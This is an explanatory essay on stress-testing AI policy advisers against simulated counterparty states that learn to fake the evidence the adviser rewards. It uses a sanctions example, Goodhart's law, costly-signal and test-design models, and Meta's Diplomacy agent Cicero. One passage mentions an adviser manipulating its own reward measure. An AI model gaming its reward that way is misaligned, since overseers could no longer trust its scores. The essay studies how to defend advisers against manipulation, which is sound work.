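# Stress-testing the evidence proxies of AI policy advisers against simulated states that learn to game them

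## An adviser, the evidence it relies on and a state that wants to fool it

An AI policy adviser is an AI system that recommends policy to a government. Its developers train or score it on some measure of success, which in foreign policy often has to come from evidence about another state, such as satellite images of troops leaving a border or a clean inspection report. That other state, the counterparty, has its own interest in what the adviser recommends. If it works out which evidence earns a favourable recommendation, it may produce that evidence without the conduct the evidence is supposed to show. For example, it could pull back the brigades that satellites photograph but keep the depots that would let them return within a week. Stress-testing an adviser means testing it against simulated counterparties that learn to do this, and measuring how much the government would lose.

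### What governments use today

Most AI in foreign ministries is still office software. The US State Department's chatbot, StateChat, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*), and the department has cleared it only for sensitive but unclassified data. The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which paid for part of it, reports 98% adoption across the department's posts. Some diplomats already use AI for more than drafting and summarising. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, digest the cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days' work in an afternoon. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said in November 2026 that one can ask an AI system to draft a diplomatic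 agreement and then ask how to make the draft better reflect Russia's position (APN, 2026, *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*). *AI is changing national security bureaucracy* (Mohan) warns that the temptation to let such systems decide will grow as they come to simulate negotiations and generate options.

The systems closest to a full adviser are those that score other countries or test the terms of a deal. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) surveys several. Germany's foreign office built PREVIEW, which each quarter fed open data on armed clashes, terrorism, night-time lights and the economy into a statistical model and rated every country's risk of violent escalation within a year. Berlin used the ten highest ratings to decide where to direct preventive diplomacy and money. In late 2024 Ukrainian officials tried out Strategic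 Headwinds, a tool from a Washington think tank that drafts alternative ceasefire clauses and identifies likely spoilers. Neither tool, as Slunkin describes it, learns from a score for how other states respond to its advice, so the adviser discussed here is a short step beyond them. Slunkin already lists possible spoofing by adversaries as a weakness of today's models. In the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024), Gerald McMahon speculated that governments facing accurate AI predictions of their plans would use deception to "scramble the algorithm", and might accept short-term losses in trade or war to do so.

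### The sanctions case

Suppose State A has sanctions on State B. B has signed an agreement to leave a disputed province and stay out, and A's adviser must recommend whether to lift the sanctions. B is either sincere, in which case it will keep the agreement, or insincere, in which case it will pocket the relief and go back in. A gives each possibility a probability of one half. Relief is worth 10 to B whichever it is. For A the payoffs differ:

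| | B is sincere | B is insincere |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts sanctions | +4 | −8 |
| A keeps sanctions | 0 | 0 |

If the adviser judged perfectly, A would lift sanctions when B is sincere and keep them when B is insincere, for an expected payoff of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Always lifting them gives ½ × 4 − ½ × 8 = −2, and always keeping them gives 0. If A knows only that B is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, its best policy is therefore to keep them. The adviser can add between 0 and 2 to A's expected payoff.

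Let *p* be the probability that B is sincere. Lifting sanctions has an expected value of 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) for A, which is above zero when *p* exceeds two thirds. A starts with *p* at one half, so the evidence can justify lifting sanctions only if a sincere B is more than twice as likely as an insincere B to produce it.

A's true objective is a counterparty that keeps its agreement, which developers cannot easily train on. The usual method would be reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. The system needs many rewards, and they have to arrive reasonably soon. But it may take years to find out whether B has kept its word, and some breaches are never discovered. When A refuses relief, it never learns what B would have done with it. The completed historical cases are few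 and not much alike.

So the developers use an evidence proxy, an observable measure that stands in for the true objective. In the sanctions case, it might be a troop withdrawal that satellites can see within ninety days. The developers can use the proxy as a decision rule (recommend relief if the troops leave) or as the training reward, giving the adviser a point for every withdrawal its recommendations bring about. An adviser trained on that reward gets the same point for a staged withdrawal as for a real one, so nothing in its training would teach it to tell them apart.

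### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Most people know a later wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made the idea more exact. A regulator (here State A) has a goal *G* that it cannot observe, so it accepts whatever scores above some threshold on a metric *M*. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection breaks the statistical relationship between *M* and *G*.

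They distinguish four ways for that to happen, all of which are possible in the sanctions case. In the regressional form, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. For example, some of the states that withdraw the most troops merely had a rotation due. Every inexact metric has this problem. In the extremal form, the relationship held over the range that A had observed but fails outside it. Partial pullbacks may have gone with good faith in the past, while emptying a whole province overnight may mean something else. The causal form comes from the regulator's own intervention. If A pays for the trains that take B's soldiers home, A can no longer learn much about B from the withdrawal.

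These three forms need no opponent. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, the agent knows the metric and chooses accordingly. They model the regulator's metric as *G* + *X*, where *X* is the error, and the agent selects for situations in which its own goal multiplied by *X* is large. Across all possible situations, the agent's selection rule is uncorrelated with its goal (if *X* is normally distributed), but the two are positively correlated among the situations that pass the regulator's threshold, so the regulator's own filter helps the agent. For instance, B thins out its forces along the stretch of border that A's satellites watch, and A then selects for thin forces there.

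The other route is through incentives, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regulator rewards the agent according to the metric, so the agent wants to improve the metric in addition to whatever it wanted before. It then looks for a cause of the metric that was constant or invisible when the regulator chose the metric, and changes that cause. Sanctions relief fits this pattern closely. Before A offered relief for withdrawals, B had little reason to take soldiers out of uniform and leave them in place, so the number of soldiers out of uniform hardly varied and none of A's models would have included it. Once A makes the offer, that number is the easiest thing for an insincere B to change.

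In machine learning, "adversarial Goodhart" can also mean that a trained system itself manipulates its reward measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term this way and judges its own models too weak to do it. An adviser could go wrong in that way too, but the danger here comes from the state trying to fool it, and remains even if the adviser is entirely honest.

How bad can it get? Let a sincere B always withdraw its troops, and let an insincere B stage a withdrawal with probability *q*. If A lifts sanctions whenever it sees a withdrawal, it expects

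½ × 4 − ½ × *q* × 8 = 2 − 4*q*.

With no faking, A gets the full 2. If insincere states fake half the time, the rule is worth 0, no better than refusing everyone, and if they always fake, it is worth −2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction between a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. That result is of limited help to A, because an insincere B chooses the gap instead of drawing it from a distribution, and chooses a large one wherever that brings relief.

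### Talk, costly signals and facts that one can check

The obvious remedy is better evidence, and evidence differs a good deal in how easily a state can fake it.

Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and commits the sender to nothing. In September 1938 Hitler told a crowd in Berlin that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and less than six months later German troops were in Prague. Cheap talk can carry information between parties who want the same thing. But a sincere B and an insincere B both want A to believe the promise, so both make it, and A learns nothing from it.

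A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a state's intention because a state without that intention would lose too much by doing it. When Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and addressed the Israeli parliament, his foreign minister resigned and several Arab governments turned on him. A leader who meant to carry on the war would have gained very little in return for that damage. The act has to hurt an insincere state more than a sincere one, because observers cannot tell the two apart if it hurts both equally.

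Verifiable evidence is a fact that the observer can check for itself. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, American inspectors watched crews destroy missiles at Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors did the same in the United States. The inspectors could confirm that those missiles were gone, but they could only infer that the other side had no others and intended to build none. Similarly, a satellite image can show that B's barracks are empty today, but A has to make an inference when it uses an evidence proxy built on that image to make a judgement about next year. An insincere B tries to make that inference wrong, and the barracks may really be empty.

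### Best responses and exploitability

The terms for measuring the damage come from game theory. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most when the other players' strategies are fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to play paper. This wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter. If a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, the player gains an average of a quarter of a point per round.

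Exploitability is how much a policy loses, measured on the true objective, when the opponent plays the most damaging response. The rock-lover's exploitability is a quarter of a point. A player who mixes the three moves equally has an exploitability of zero, because nothing the opponent does can push the average below a draw. In that game the most damaging response is also the opponent's best response, since every point that one player wins the other loses. In the sanctions case the two can differ. Faking always hurts A, but B gains only 10 from relief, so it will not fake if the faking cost, which is what it must spend to produce the evidence without the conduct, is higher than 10. A tester who ignores this difference will report attacks that no real state would make.

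Self-play is an easy source of opponents. A system learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play has produced very strong players of board games. However, a copy of the adviser playing State B starts with the adviser's own habits and may never find the trick with the uniforms.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show gaming

Developers normally check a model on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. The sanctions adviser's test set would contain past agreements, with the evidence available at the time and a record of which states kept their word. Suppose every sincere state in this record withdrew its troops, and so did one in ten insincere states, for reasons of their own. The withdrawal rule then scores 2 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.6 out of a possible 2, and A adopts it.

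From then on, withdrawals bring relief, so insincere states have a reason to stage them that the states in the record never had. If all of them do, *q* rises from 0.1 to 1 and A's expected payoff falls from 1.6 to −2. Rerunning the test set would still give 1.6, because every case in it ended before the rule existed. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of how often states faked withdrawals when doing so brought no relief. Slunkin reports accuracy above 98% for the European Commission's index of conflict risk across 191 countries, and any such figure is open to the same doubt if governments come to care about their rating. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this problem with Campbell's law, the principle that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

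A should add known deceptions to the test set, and an adviser that falls for one needs fixing. But those deceptions were designed to beat the rules and sensors of their time, and a counterparty facing a new rule will look for the gap in that rule. Keeping the rule secret delays this for a while, since B cannot target a rule it does not know, but B can watch which of its actions bring relief. Even with known deceptions added, the test set would still lack a B that reacts to the adviser's rule.

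### The order of the test

The testers first list every piece of evidence that moves the adviser's recommendation and estimate how hard each would be for an insincere state to fake. They then decide what the simulated opponent knows about the adviser. Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, shows why this choice matters. Next they build an adaptive opponent, which changes its play in response to the adviser through training, search or reasoning over repeated rounds. They may keep it close to human-regularised play, which seeks reward but is penalised for departing from what human players do. They let the opponent attack and score the results on the true objective, never on the evidence proxy. They then retrain the adviser against the exploits they find, which are courses of action that satisfy the proxy while defeating the objective, and attack again with an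 opponent the adviser has not faced. Finally, they check whether the simulated opponent behaves as a state would, especially if it is built on a language model, and whether it passes a backtest, which tests if the simulation reproduces deceptions that states are known to have carried out.

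## Working out what each piece of evidence would cost to fake

For every item of evidence that can change the adviser's recommendation, the testers write down two numbers: what a sincere counterparty gives up to produce the item, and the faking cost. Both numbers include more than money. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, also count expected fines, damage to reputation and having to behave differently from how one would like. For State B, the largest entry may be the weeks in which its best brigades cannot fight. The testers have to convert all of this into the units they use to value sanctions relief, because B will compare the cost with the relief.

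### The separation condition

Suppose State A promises relief to any state that produces a certain item of evidence. A sincere B will produce the item if that costs it less than the 10 that relief is worth, and an insincere B will fake it if the fake costs less than 10. The item therefore separates sincere states from insincere ones when

cost to the sincere < value of the reward < cost of faking.

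If both inequalities hold, only sincere states produce the evidence, and A gets its full expected payoff of 2. If faking costs less than 10, every insincere state fakes, and A's payoff drops to −2 if it keeps its promise. If the evidence costs a sincere state more than 10, nobody produces it, A never lifts sanctions, and its payoff is 0. A cannot add demands without limit, because each one also raises the sincere state's cost.

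All three numbers are estimates, so the testers should enter ranges and check the unfavourable ends. A fake that costs 12 deters a B that values relief at 10, but not one that values it at 13. Even when budgets are public, the estimates are rough. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) estimates that the United States pays about $260 million a year to keep nuclear weapons at a European base as a sign of commitment to its allies. Quek spread the projected ten-year cost of the whole American arsenal over 3,800 warheads and assumed 20 warheads per base. He also pointed out that the risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon, which does not appear in any budget, may impress an observer more than the money does.

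### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), the usual starting point in international relations, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the commitment turns out to be false. In Fearon's account, that suffering comes from audience costs, the punishment a domestic public inflicts on a leader who backs down.

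The separation condition applies most directly to sunk costs, which B pays before A decides and never recovers. But the cost still has to be higher for an insincere B. If B publicly burned 5 units of its own money, either kind of B would come out 5 ahead once relief arrived. Equal costs can separate states in a crisis, where a resolved state cares more about the prize than a bluffer does, but both kinds of B value relief equally. Quek traces signals with unequal costs to the economist Michael Spence, who described a seller's signal whose cost varies with the quality of the product. A withdrawal can work this way because a sincere B has no further use for its bases in the province, while an insincere B has to pay for the trains and also keep the means to come back.

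Sunk costs fail as evidence when the fake is cheaper than A believes. They can also fail when B was honest at the start, because a sunk cost, by Fearon's definition, does not change what the state gains or loses by its later choice. If B withdraws sincerely in spring and a new government takes office in autumn, the money spent on the trains gives that government no reason to stay out of the province.

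Tied hands put the cost in that later choice. A sincere B expects to pay nothing, because it will not break its word. An insincere B expects to pay the penalty multiplied by the chance that the penalty ever falls due, so the condition becomes

0 < value of the reward < penalty × chance of paying it.

For example, suppose B's president stakes his career on the agreement in a televised speech, and would lose the equivalent of 15 if the public punished him for breaking it. If there is a 60% chance that the public finds out and punishes him, his expected loss is 9 and he still gains by lying. At 80%, the expected loss is 12 and he no longer gains. The signal therefore fails if the president controls the press, can hide the breach or expects to leave office first. It can also fail because an honest government may refuse to make such a pledge, fearing that it will have to send troops back for a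 good reason, such as an attack on civilians in the province.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to treaties and international organisations, which can bind a state's later conduct or reveal its present intentions. The testers need to know which of the two a piece of evidence does. If B joins an inspection treaty that it can leave at a month's notice, joining is some evidence of B's current intentions but does little to hold B to them.

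Quek adds two mechanisms, instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. They are risky evidence for A when B can stop paying, because an insincere B will pay until relief arrives and then stop. The testers should count only the instalments that fall due before relief and those that B cannot escape. A state pays reducible costs now and can recover them by keeping its word. A refundable deposit of 12 would cost a sincere B almost nothing and an insincere B the full 12, as long as someone can tell whether B kept the agreement.

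In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. These results show what observers believe, so A cannot infer from them what faking a signal would cost an insincere state. Insincere states also have the most reason to fake the signals that people find convincing.

Real signals are also rarely pure sunk costs, and Fearon himself found few that were. Mobilising an army, for example, costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the state's chances if war comes. Leaders never bluff in the equilibria of Fearon's models, but bluffing became possible when Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, put both effects into one model. The testers should therefore enter each signal's cost net of anything else B gains from it. If B's brigades need a refit anyway, sending them home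 for three months costs an insincere B less than the railway bill.

### Pricing the sanctions evidence

A's adviser looks at three items. The first is a pledge to stay out of the province, which costs nothing whether or not B is sincere, because nobody in B would punish the government for breaking it. The second is a troop withdrawal visible to satellites, which costs 3 if B is sincere and 6 if it is not. The third is access for inspectors to B's declared depots, which costs 2 in disruption and lost secrecy if B is sincere. The analysts put the cost to an insincere B at 12, because they imagine it disguising the equipment in those depots and risking discovery.

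| Evidence that A demands | Cost to a sincere B | Faking cost, added up by item | Does it separate when relief is worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 0 | 0 | No |
| Withdrawal | 3 | 6 | No |
| Inspection access | 2 | 12 | Apparently |
| Pledge and withdrawal | 3 | 6 | No |
| All three | 5 | 18 | Apparently |

A pledge with a withdrawal fails because faking both costs an insincere B 6 and gains it 10, a profit of 4. Inspection access alone seems to work, but with a margin of only 2. All three items together also seem to work, since they cost a sincere B 5 and an insincere B 18, against the same gain of 10. Adding the withdrawal costs a sincere B another 3 but seems to widen the margin to 8, so a cautious A would ask for all three.

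Suppose B moves its equipment to an undeclared site just outside the province. Satellite images show the brigades leaving, inspectors visit every depot on the list and find nothing prohibited, and B signs the pledge. The whole operation costs B 7 and earns it relief worth 10, so B gains 3 and still has its equipment a short drive from the border. The attack runs estimate how much A then loses.

The estimate of 18 was wrong for two reasons. The analysts added up the costs as if B needed a separate trick for each item, when a single move faked them all. They also put the cost of passing the inspection at 12, the cost of the cheapest trick they had thought of, when B could pass for 7 by using the undeclared site.

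The right quantity is the cost of the cheapest complete plan:

faking cost = the lowest cost of any plan that produces all the evidence without the conduct.

Faking all three items costs at least as much as the cheapest way of faking the hardest one, because any plan that fakes all three also fakes that one. If B can carry out the separate tricks side by side, the true cost is at most their sum. When tricks share costs, the sum therefore overstates how hard the evidence is to fake. The sum can also be too low when tricks interfere with each other. For instance, if B hides the contents of its depots in the barracks, satellites may pick up the move, and B has to spend more to fool both checks.

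The timing of inspections also matters. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, give the example of a bank whose regulator checks its liquidity first and its leverage later. The bank buys liquid assets for the first check and sells them before the second, so it never has to meet both standards at once. If A photographed the barracks in March and inspected the depots in April, B could do the same by keeping its tanks in the depots in March and moving them to the barracks in April. Checking both in the same week would prevent this, though it would not help with the undeclared site. In Qiu and Shan's model, an agent pays for each change it makes to its appearance, so the total cost of cheating depends on the sequence of changes it makes to get through the tests, which a list of prices per item cannot show.

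### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

A can also make the evidence more informative by offering a smaller reward. If it demands only a withdrawal and offers partial relief worth 5 to B, the withdrawal separates, because 3 < 5 < 6. If A's own gain shrinks in proportion, its expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1, which is half of what a perfect adviser would earn but more than the 0 that A gets by refusing everyone.

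Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out a general version of this idea for decisions that come in degrees. In terms of the sanctions case, let *η* be how far B would pull back if no relief were on offer. A wants the amount of relief, *y*, to match *η*, but it sees only the actual pullback, *x*. States also differ in their gaming ability, *γ*, which is how easily they can pull back further for show. A chooses a rule

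*y* = *βx* + *β*₀,

where *β* is the weight that A puts on the evidence and *β*₀ is a constant.

B wants more relief but pays for any exaggeration. Its payoff is *y* − (*x* − *η*)²/(2*mγ*), where *m* says how easy this kind of evidence is to manipulate in general. Pulling back one more unit earns B an extra *β* in relief and costs it an extra (*x* − *η*)/(*mγ*). B stops where the two are equal, which gives

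*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

So the exaggeration grows with the weight. The more A relies on the pullback, the more the pullback reflects gaming ability instead of intention.

A's loss is the average squared gap between *y* and *η*. Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which *m* is 1, *η* and *γ* each have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If A sets *β*₀ to correct for the average amount of gaming, the loss is

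(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between states. The second is the loss from responding to differences in gaming ability. The second term rises so steeply because a higher weight makes B exaggerate more and also makes A react more strongly to the exaggeration.

A naive A uses data from before the rule existed, when *x* equalled *η*, and sets the weight at 1. B then games the evidence, and A's loss is 1, the same as if it had ignored the evidence. Suppose A then collects fresh data and refits its rule by regression. The best weight given B's behaviour under the old weight *β* is 1/(1 + *β*²), so A moves to 0.5. B now games less and the data improve, so the next refit gives 0.8. Further refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where the loss is 0.318.

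A can do better by committing to a weight of 0.59, which lowers the loss to 0.289. The loss has two parts, the error in the best estimate A could make from the data and the further error from not using that estimate. At 0.68 the second part is zero, because A is using its data as well as it can. A small cut in the weight adds little to the second part, which rises slowly at first, but it immediately reduces gaming and so makes the data more accurate. At a weight of 0.59, the error in the best estimate has fallen from 0.318 to 0.258, while the error from not using that estimate has risen to only 0.031.

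A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain. Once B has adapted to it, a regression on the new data gives a weight of 0.74. A developer who keeps refitting the adviser to the latest data would therefore raise the weight, B would start gaming more, and the weight would drift back towards 0.68. To prevent this, somebody has to keep the adviser relying on the evidence less than its own data seem to justify.

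The best weight to put on a piece of evidence falls as the stakes rise, at least when better-intentioned states are no worse at gaming than others. A should therefore trust a withdrawal less when it is deciding on a large relief package than on a small one. When there are several kinds of evidence, Frankel and Kartik expect the weight to fall most for those that are easiest to manipulate. They suggest that credit scorers should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on current use of credit, if the history is harder to change. The analysts' cost estimates imply that A should rely on inspections, but the undeclared site makes inspections misleading.

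The argument for a lower weight depends on what A wants and what it knows. If all states had the same gaming ability, A could subtract the exaggeration and lose nothing. If A values the pullback for its own sake, because fewer soldiers at the border make an accidental clash less likely, it may want a higher weight to encourage a larger pullback. Frankel and Kartik also consider only rules in which relief rises in a straight line with the evidence, which excludes a decision to either lift sanctions or keep them.

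### Setting the pass mark above the true threshold

Perez-Richet and Skreta study the yes-or-no case, in which an agent always wants approval and a receiver wants to approve it only if its true quality reaches a baseline. A test measures quality, but the agent can secretly make its quality look higher, at a cost that increases with the size of the lie. In one of their examples, manufacturers fitted some cars with defeat devices, software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road.

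Suppose A wants to lift sanctions only if B will really keep at least 10 battalions out of the province. B can fake the withdrawal of extra battalions at a cost of 2 each. Relief is worth 10 to B, so it is willing to fake up to five. If A sets the pass mark at 10, any B that would really keep out five or more can reach it, and A will wrongly lift sanctions on those that would keep out only five to nine.

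Now let A set the mark at 15. A state that will keep out nine battalions would have to fake six, at a cost of 12, so it gives up. A state that will keep out 12 fakes three for 6 and passes. One that will keep out exactly 10 fakes five, breaks even and, in the model, goes ahead. Every state that meets A's true standard passes and every state below it fails. The rule for finding the mark is

pass mark = true threshold + value of the reward ÷ cost of faking one unit,

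or 10 + 10/2 = 15. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove the result for a much wider class of costs: where faking is expensive enough, the receiver does best to raise the mark until an agent exactly at the baseline is only just willing to fake its way up to it.

An odd consequence is that good states have to cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that every optimal test in their setting involves it. The burden falls on sincere states between the two thresholds, which have to fake evidence to get the result they deserve. A government might reasonably dislike a rule that gives its better partners a reason to deceive it.

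The method also works only if A can raise the threshold far enough. If B has only 12 battalions in the province, A cannot ask for 15. With the threshold at 12, a state that will keep nine battalions out can fake the other three at a cost of 6 and still gain 4. When faking costs are in the middle range, A's best response is to give a state that honestly shows nine battalions a 40% chance of relief instead of guaranteed relief. That chance is also worth 4, so the state gains nothing by faking. A foreign ministry is unlikely to decide sanctions by lottery, but partial relief with the same value to B would have much the same effect. At still lower faking costs, A must sometimes refuse relief even to states that show all 12. When faking costs nothing, the test is worthless and A can rely only on its prior beliefs, as with cheap talk.

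Detection helps most when evidence is easy to fake. If A can tell how much B has falsified, A can issue several grades instead of a pass or a fail, and lower each grade as the falsification increases. B then loses part of what it hoped to gain, even if faking takes it very little effort. This gives the adviser a reason to report how suspicious the evidence looks alongside its recommendation.

Qiu and Shan also find that strict tests are best when there are several tests and the agent can only fake its attributes. They assume that the principal must never accept an unqualified agent and, subject to that, wants to accept as many qualified ones as possible. The best design combines tests stricter than the true criteria with an easy procedure, in which the agent takes the tests one after another in a known order. The strict tests keep out the unqualified but also some of the qualified, and the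 easy procedure lets some of those back in. The advice to photograph and inspect in the same week is therefore sound if A keeps its present standards, but if A raises them, it might do better to check one thing at a time.

*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary draft, supports leaving B's pledge out of the score. The paper separates soft information, which an agent can misstate at no cost, from semi-hard information, which it can falsify at a cost. B's pledge is soft, and its withdrawal is semi-hard. A score-based mechanism decides only on the semi-hard part, the submitted score, and ignores whatever else the agent claims. The paper proves that ignoring these claims leaves the designer no worse off under certain conditions, one of which is that the best design does not randomize which score it tells agents to submit. Asking agents about themselves can help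 when the designer also cares what they spend on faking, which A's adviser does not. In the paper's example, a college does better by first asking applicants about themselves and then varying the admission rule with the answer.

### What the models take as known

Each of these models starts with a description of what the agent can do and at what cost. Frankel and Kartik's designer knows how gaming ability is distributed among the agents. Perez-Richet and Skreta's designer knows the cost of making any true state look like any other. Qiu and Shan mostly measure the cost of a fake as the distance between the true attributes and the false ones. A's analysts have no such description of B, though assuming one is reasonable for finding out what a good test looks like.

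The test can fail if A misjudges the cost of faking. Suppose A assumes that faking a battalion costs 2 when it really costs 1. The mark of 15 then admits every state that would keep out five or more, as the mark of 10 did before. If A instead assumes a cost of 1 when the real cost is 2, it sets the mark at 20 and turns away sincere states that would keep out between 10 and 14.

Missing a method of faking does more damage than misjudging the cost of a known one. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that a bigger lie always costs more, which is why a higher mark deters the worst states. The undeclared site breaks that assumption. If B can hide its whole force there at a cost of 7, that cost is the same whether the mark is 10 or 15, and no mark will deter B while relief is worth 10. Defeat devices were probably similar, since software that recognises a test costs about as much to write for a dirty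 engine as for a fairly clean one. A regulator who assumed that cheating would cost as much as rebuilding the engine would have thought the test safe.

The testers give a simulated attacker a list of basic actions with prices, such as moving a battalion, renting a warehouse or delaying an inspector, and it searches for the cheapest combination that produces all the evidence without the conduct. Nobody has to think of the undeclared site in advance, as long as the simulation lets B put equipment somewhere it has not declared. The models can then turn the cheapest plan's cost into a weight or a pass mark. The attacker cannot correct errors in the price list. If the analysts think that trucks cost twice what B pays for them, every plan that uses trucks will look more expensive than it is.

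If the search finds a workable plan that costs 7, and the prices are right, then faking the evidence costs at most 7. Finding no plan below 10 is less conclusive, because the evidence may be sound or the attacker may not have been good enough to find the plan.

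## Deciding what the opponent knows: the case of Cicero

An attacker searching for the cheapest fake needs some idea of what A will accept. The undeclared site costs B 7 and brings relief worth 10, but B can be confident in that plan only if it knows that A looks at the barracks and the declared depots and nowhere else. The testers therefore have to settle what the simulated B knows about the adviser before the attack starts. Four levels cover most of the possibilities:

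- Nothing: B does not know how A decides, and may not know that A uses an AI adviser.
- Past behaviour: B has seen which states received relief and what they did beforehand.
- Objective: B knows what the developers rewarded the adviser for, such as withdrawals visible within ninety days, but not how the adviser weighs the evidence.
- Full decision rule: B has the rule itself, or a copy of the adviser, and can try out any plan on it before acting.

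In the best-known games played by Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, its opponents didn't know an AI was playing. In later games they did, and some treated it differently. Cicero dates from 2022, and its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its skill is now mainly of historical interest. But the changes in how people played against it still matter for testing an adviser.

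### The game

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power from 1901 onwards. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who takes 18 of those centres wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once. An attack on an equal defender without help usually fails, so players need one another's support, but they are free to break their promises.

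Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908. If nobody had won by then, each player's score was the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. A player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each would score 100/196, or 51%. The average score is always one seventh, or about 14.3%.

### How Cicero predicted other players

Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can in principle make the system unbeatable in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Diplomacy also requires cooperation, and the copies may settle on habits that no human partner shares. DORA, an earlier agent that learned without any human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that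 DORA's average score was only 13% in a tournament against people in the full game without messages.

Cicero's developers started from human play instead. In December 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described how they trained a model to imitate the moves in about 125,000 online games, of which some 40,000 included the players' messages. Given the board and the conversation so far, this model estimates how likely a person would be to choose each action. Cicero then adjusted the estimate with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that every player wants a high score but also tends to do what people normally do. A player's utility is

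*U* = *u*(*π*) − *λ* × *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*).

Here *π* is the player's policy, the probability it gives to each action, and *u*(*π*) is its expected score under that policy, given how the others play. The human-imitation policy is *τ*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as *π* puts more weight on actions that people rarely take. The number *λ* sets how strongly the player is penalised for departing from *τ*. This is the human-regularised play mentioned earlier, and testers can use the same idea to anchor a simulated state to human data.

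If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best policy under this utility gives each action a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*. So *λ* is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds of an action by e, or about 2.7. With a large *λ*, the player does roughly what people do. With a small one, it takes whatever scores best, however unusual.

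For example, suppose England has promised not to attack, and people who send such a message in such a position keep their word 90% of the time. The formula gives these chances that England will keep its promise:

| *λ* | Attacking would gain England 1 percentage point | Attacking would gain England 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 87% |
| 0.03 | 87% | 24% |
| 0.003 | 24% | 0% |

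Cicero did not know how calculating its opponents were, so it spread its bets over six values of *λ* from 0.001 to 0.3. Averaged over those six, the chance that England keeps its promise is about 61% if attacking gains it one point and 31% if attacking gains it ten. (Cicero also raised *λ* when the outcome of a position was uncertain, and multiplied it by ten on the opening turn.)

In Cicero, a promise raised the imitation model's estimate that the sender would cooperate, and piKL lowered the estimate again if the sender stood to gain by cheating. No component judged during play whether a message was a lie, but the developers did use a lie score when preparing some of the training data. They removed the 5% of turns that a model rated most likely to make the recipient complain afterwards, in words such as "you lied to me last turn".

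Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a position where Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees and offers to pull its fleet out of the Channel, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so and withdraws its own fleet. If England says it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. In a third version, England agrees on condition that France also vacates Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

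Without the adjustment for self-interest, an agent is easy to fool. The developers ran 280 games for each pairing of one kind of agent against six of another. Against six agents that only imitated people, an opponent's results depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, regardless of content. The imitation agents had learned from human games that players who write a lot of friendly messages tend to be friendly. Opponents could therefore produce this evidence without being friendly, just as B can produce a withdrawal. Sending more messages to Cicero made almost no difference to an opponent's results.

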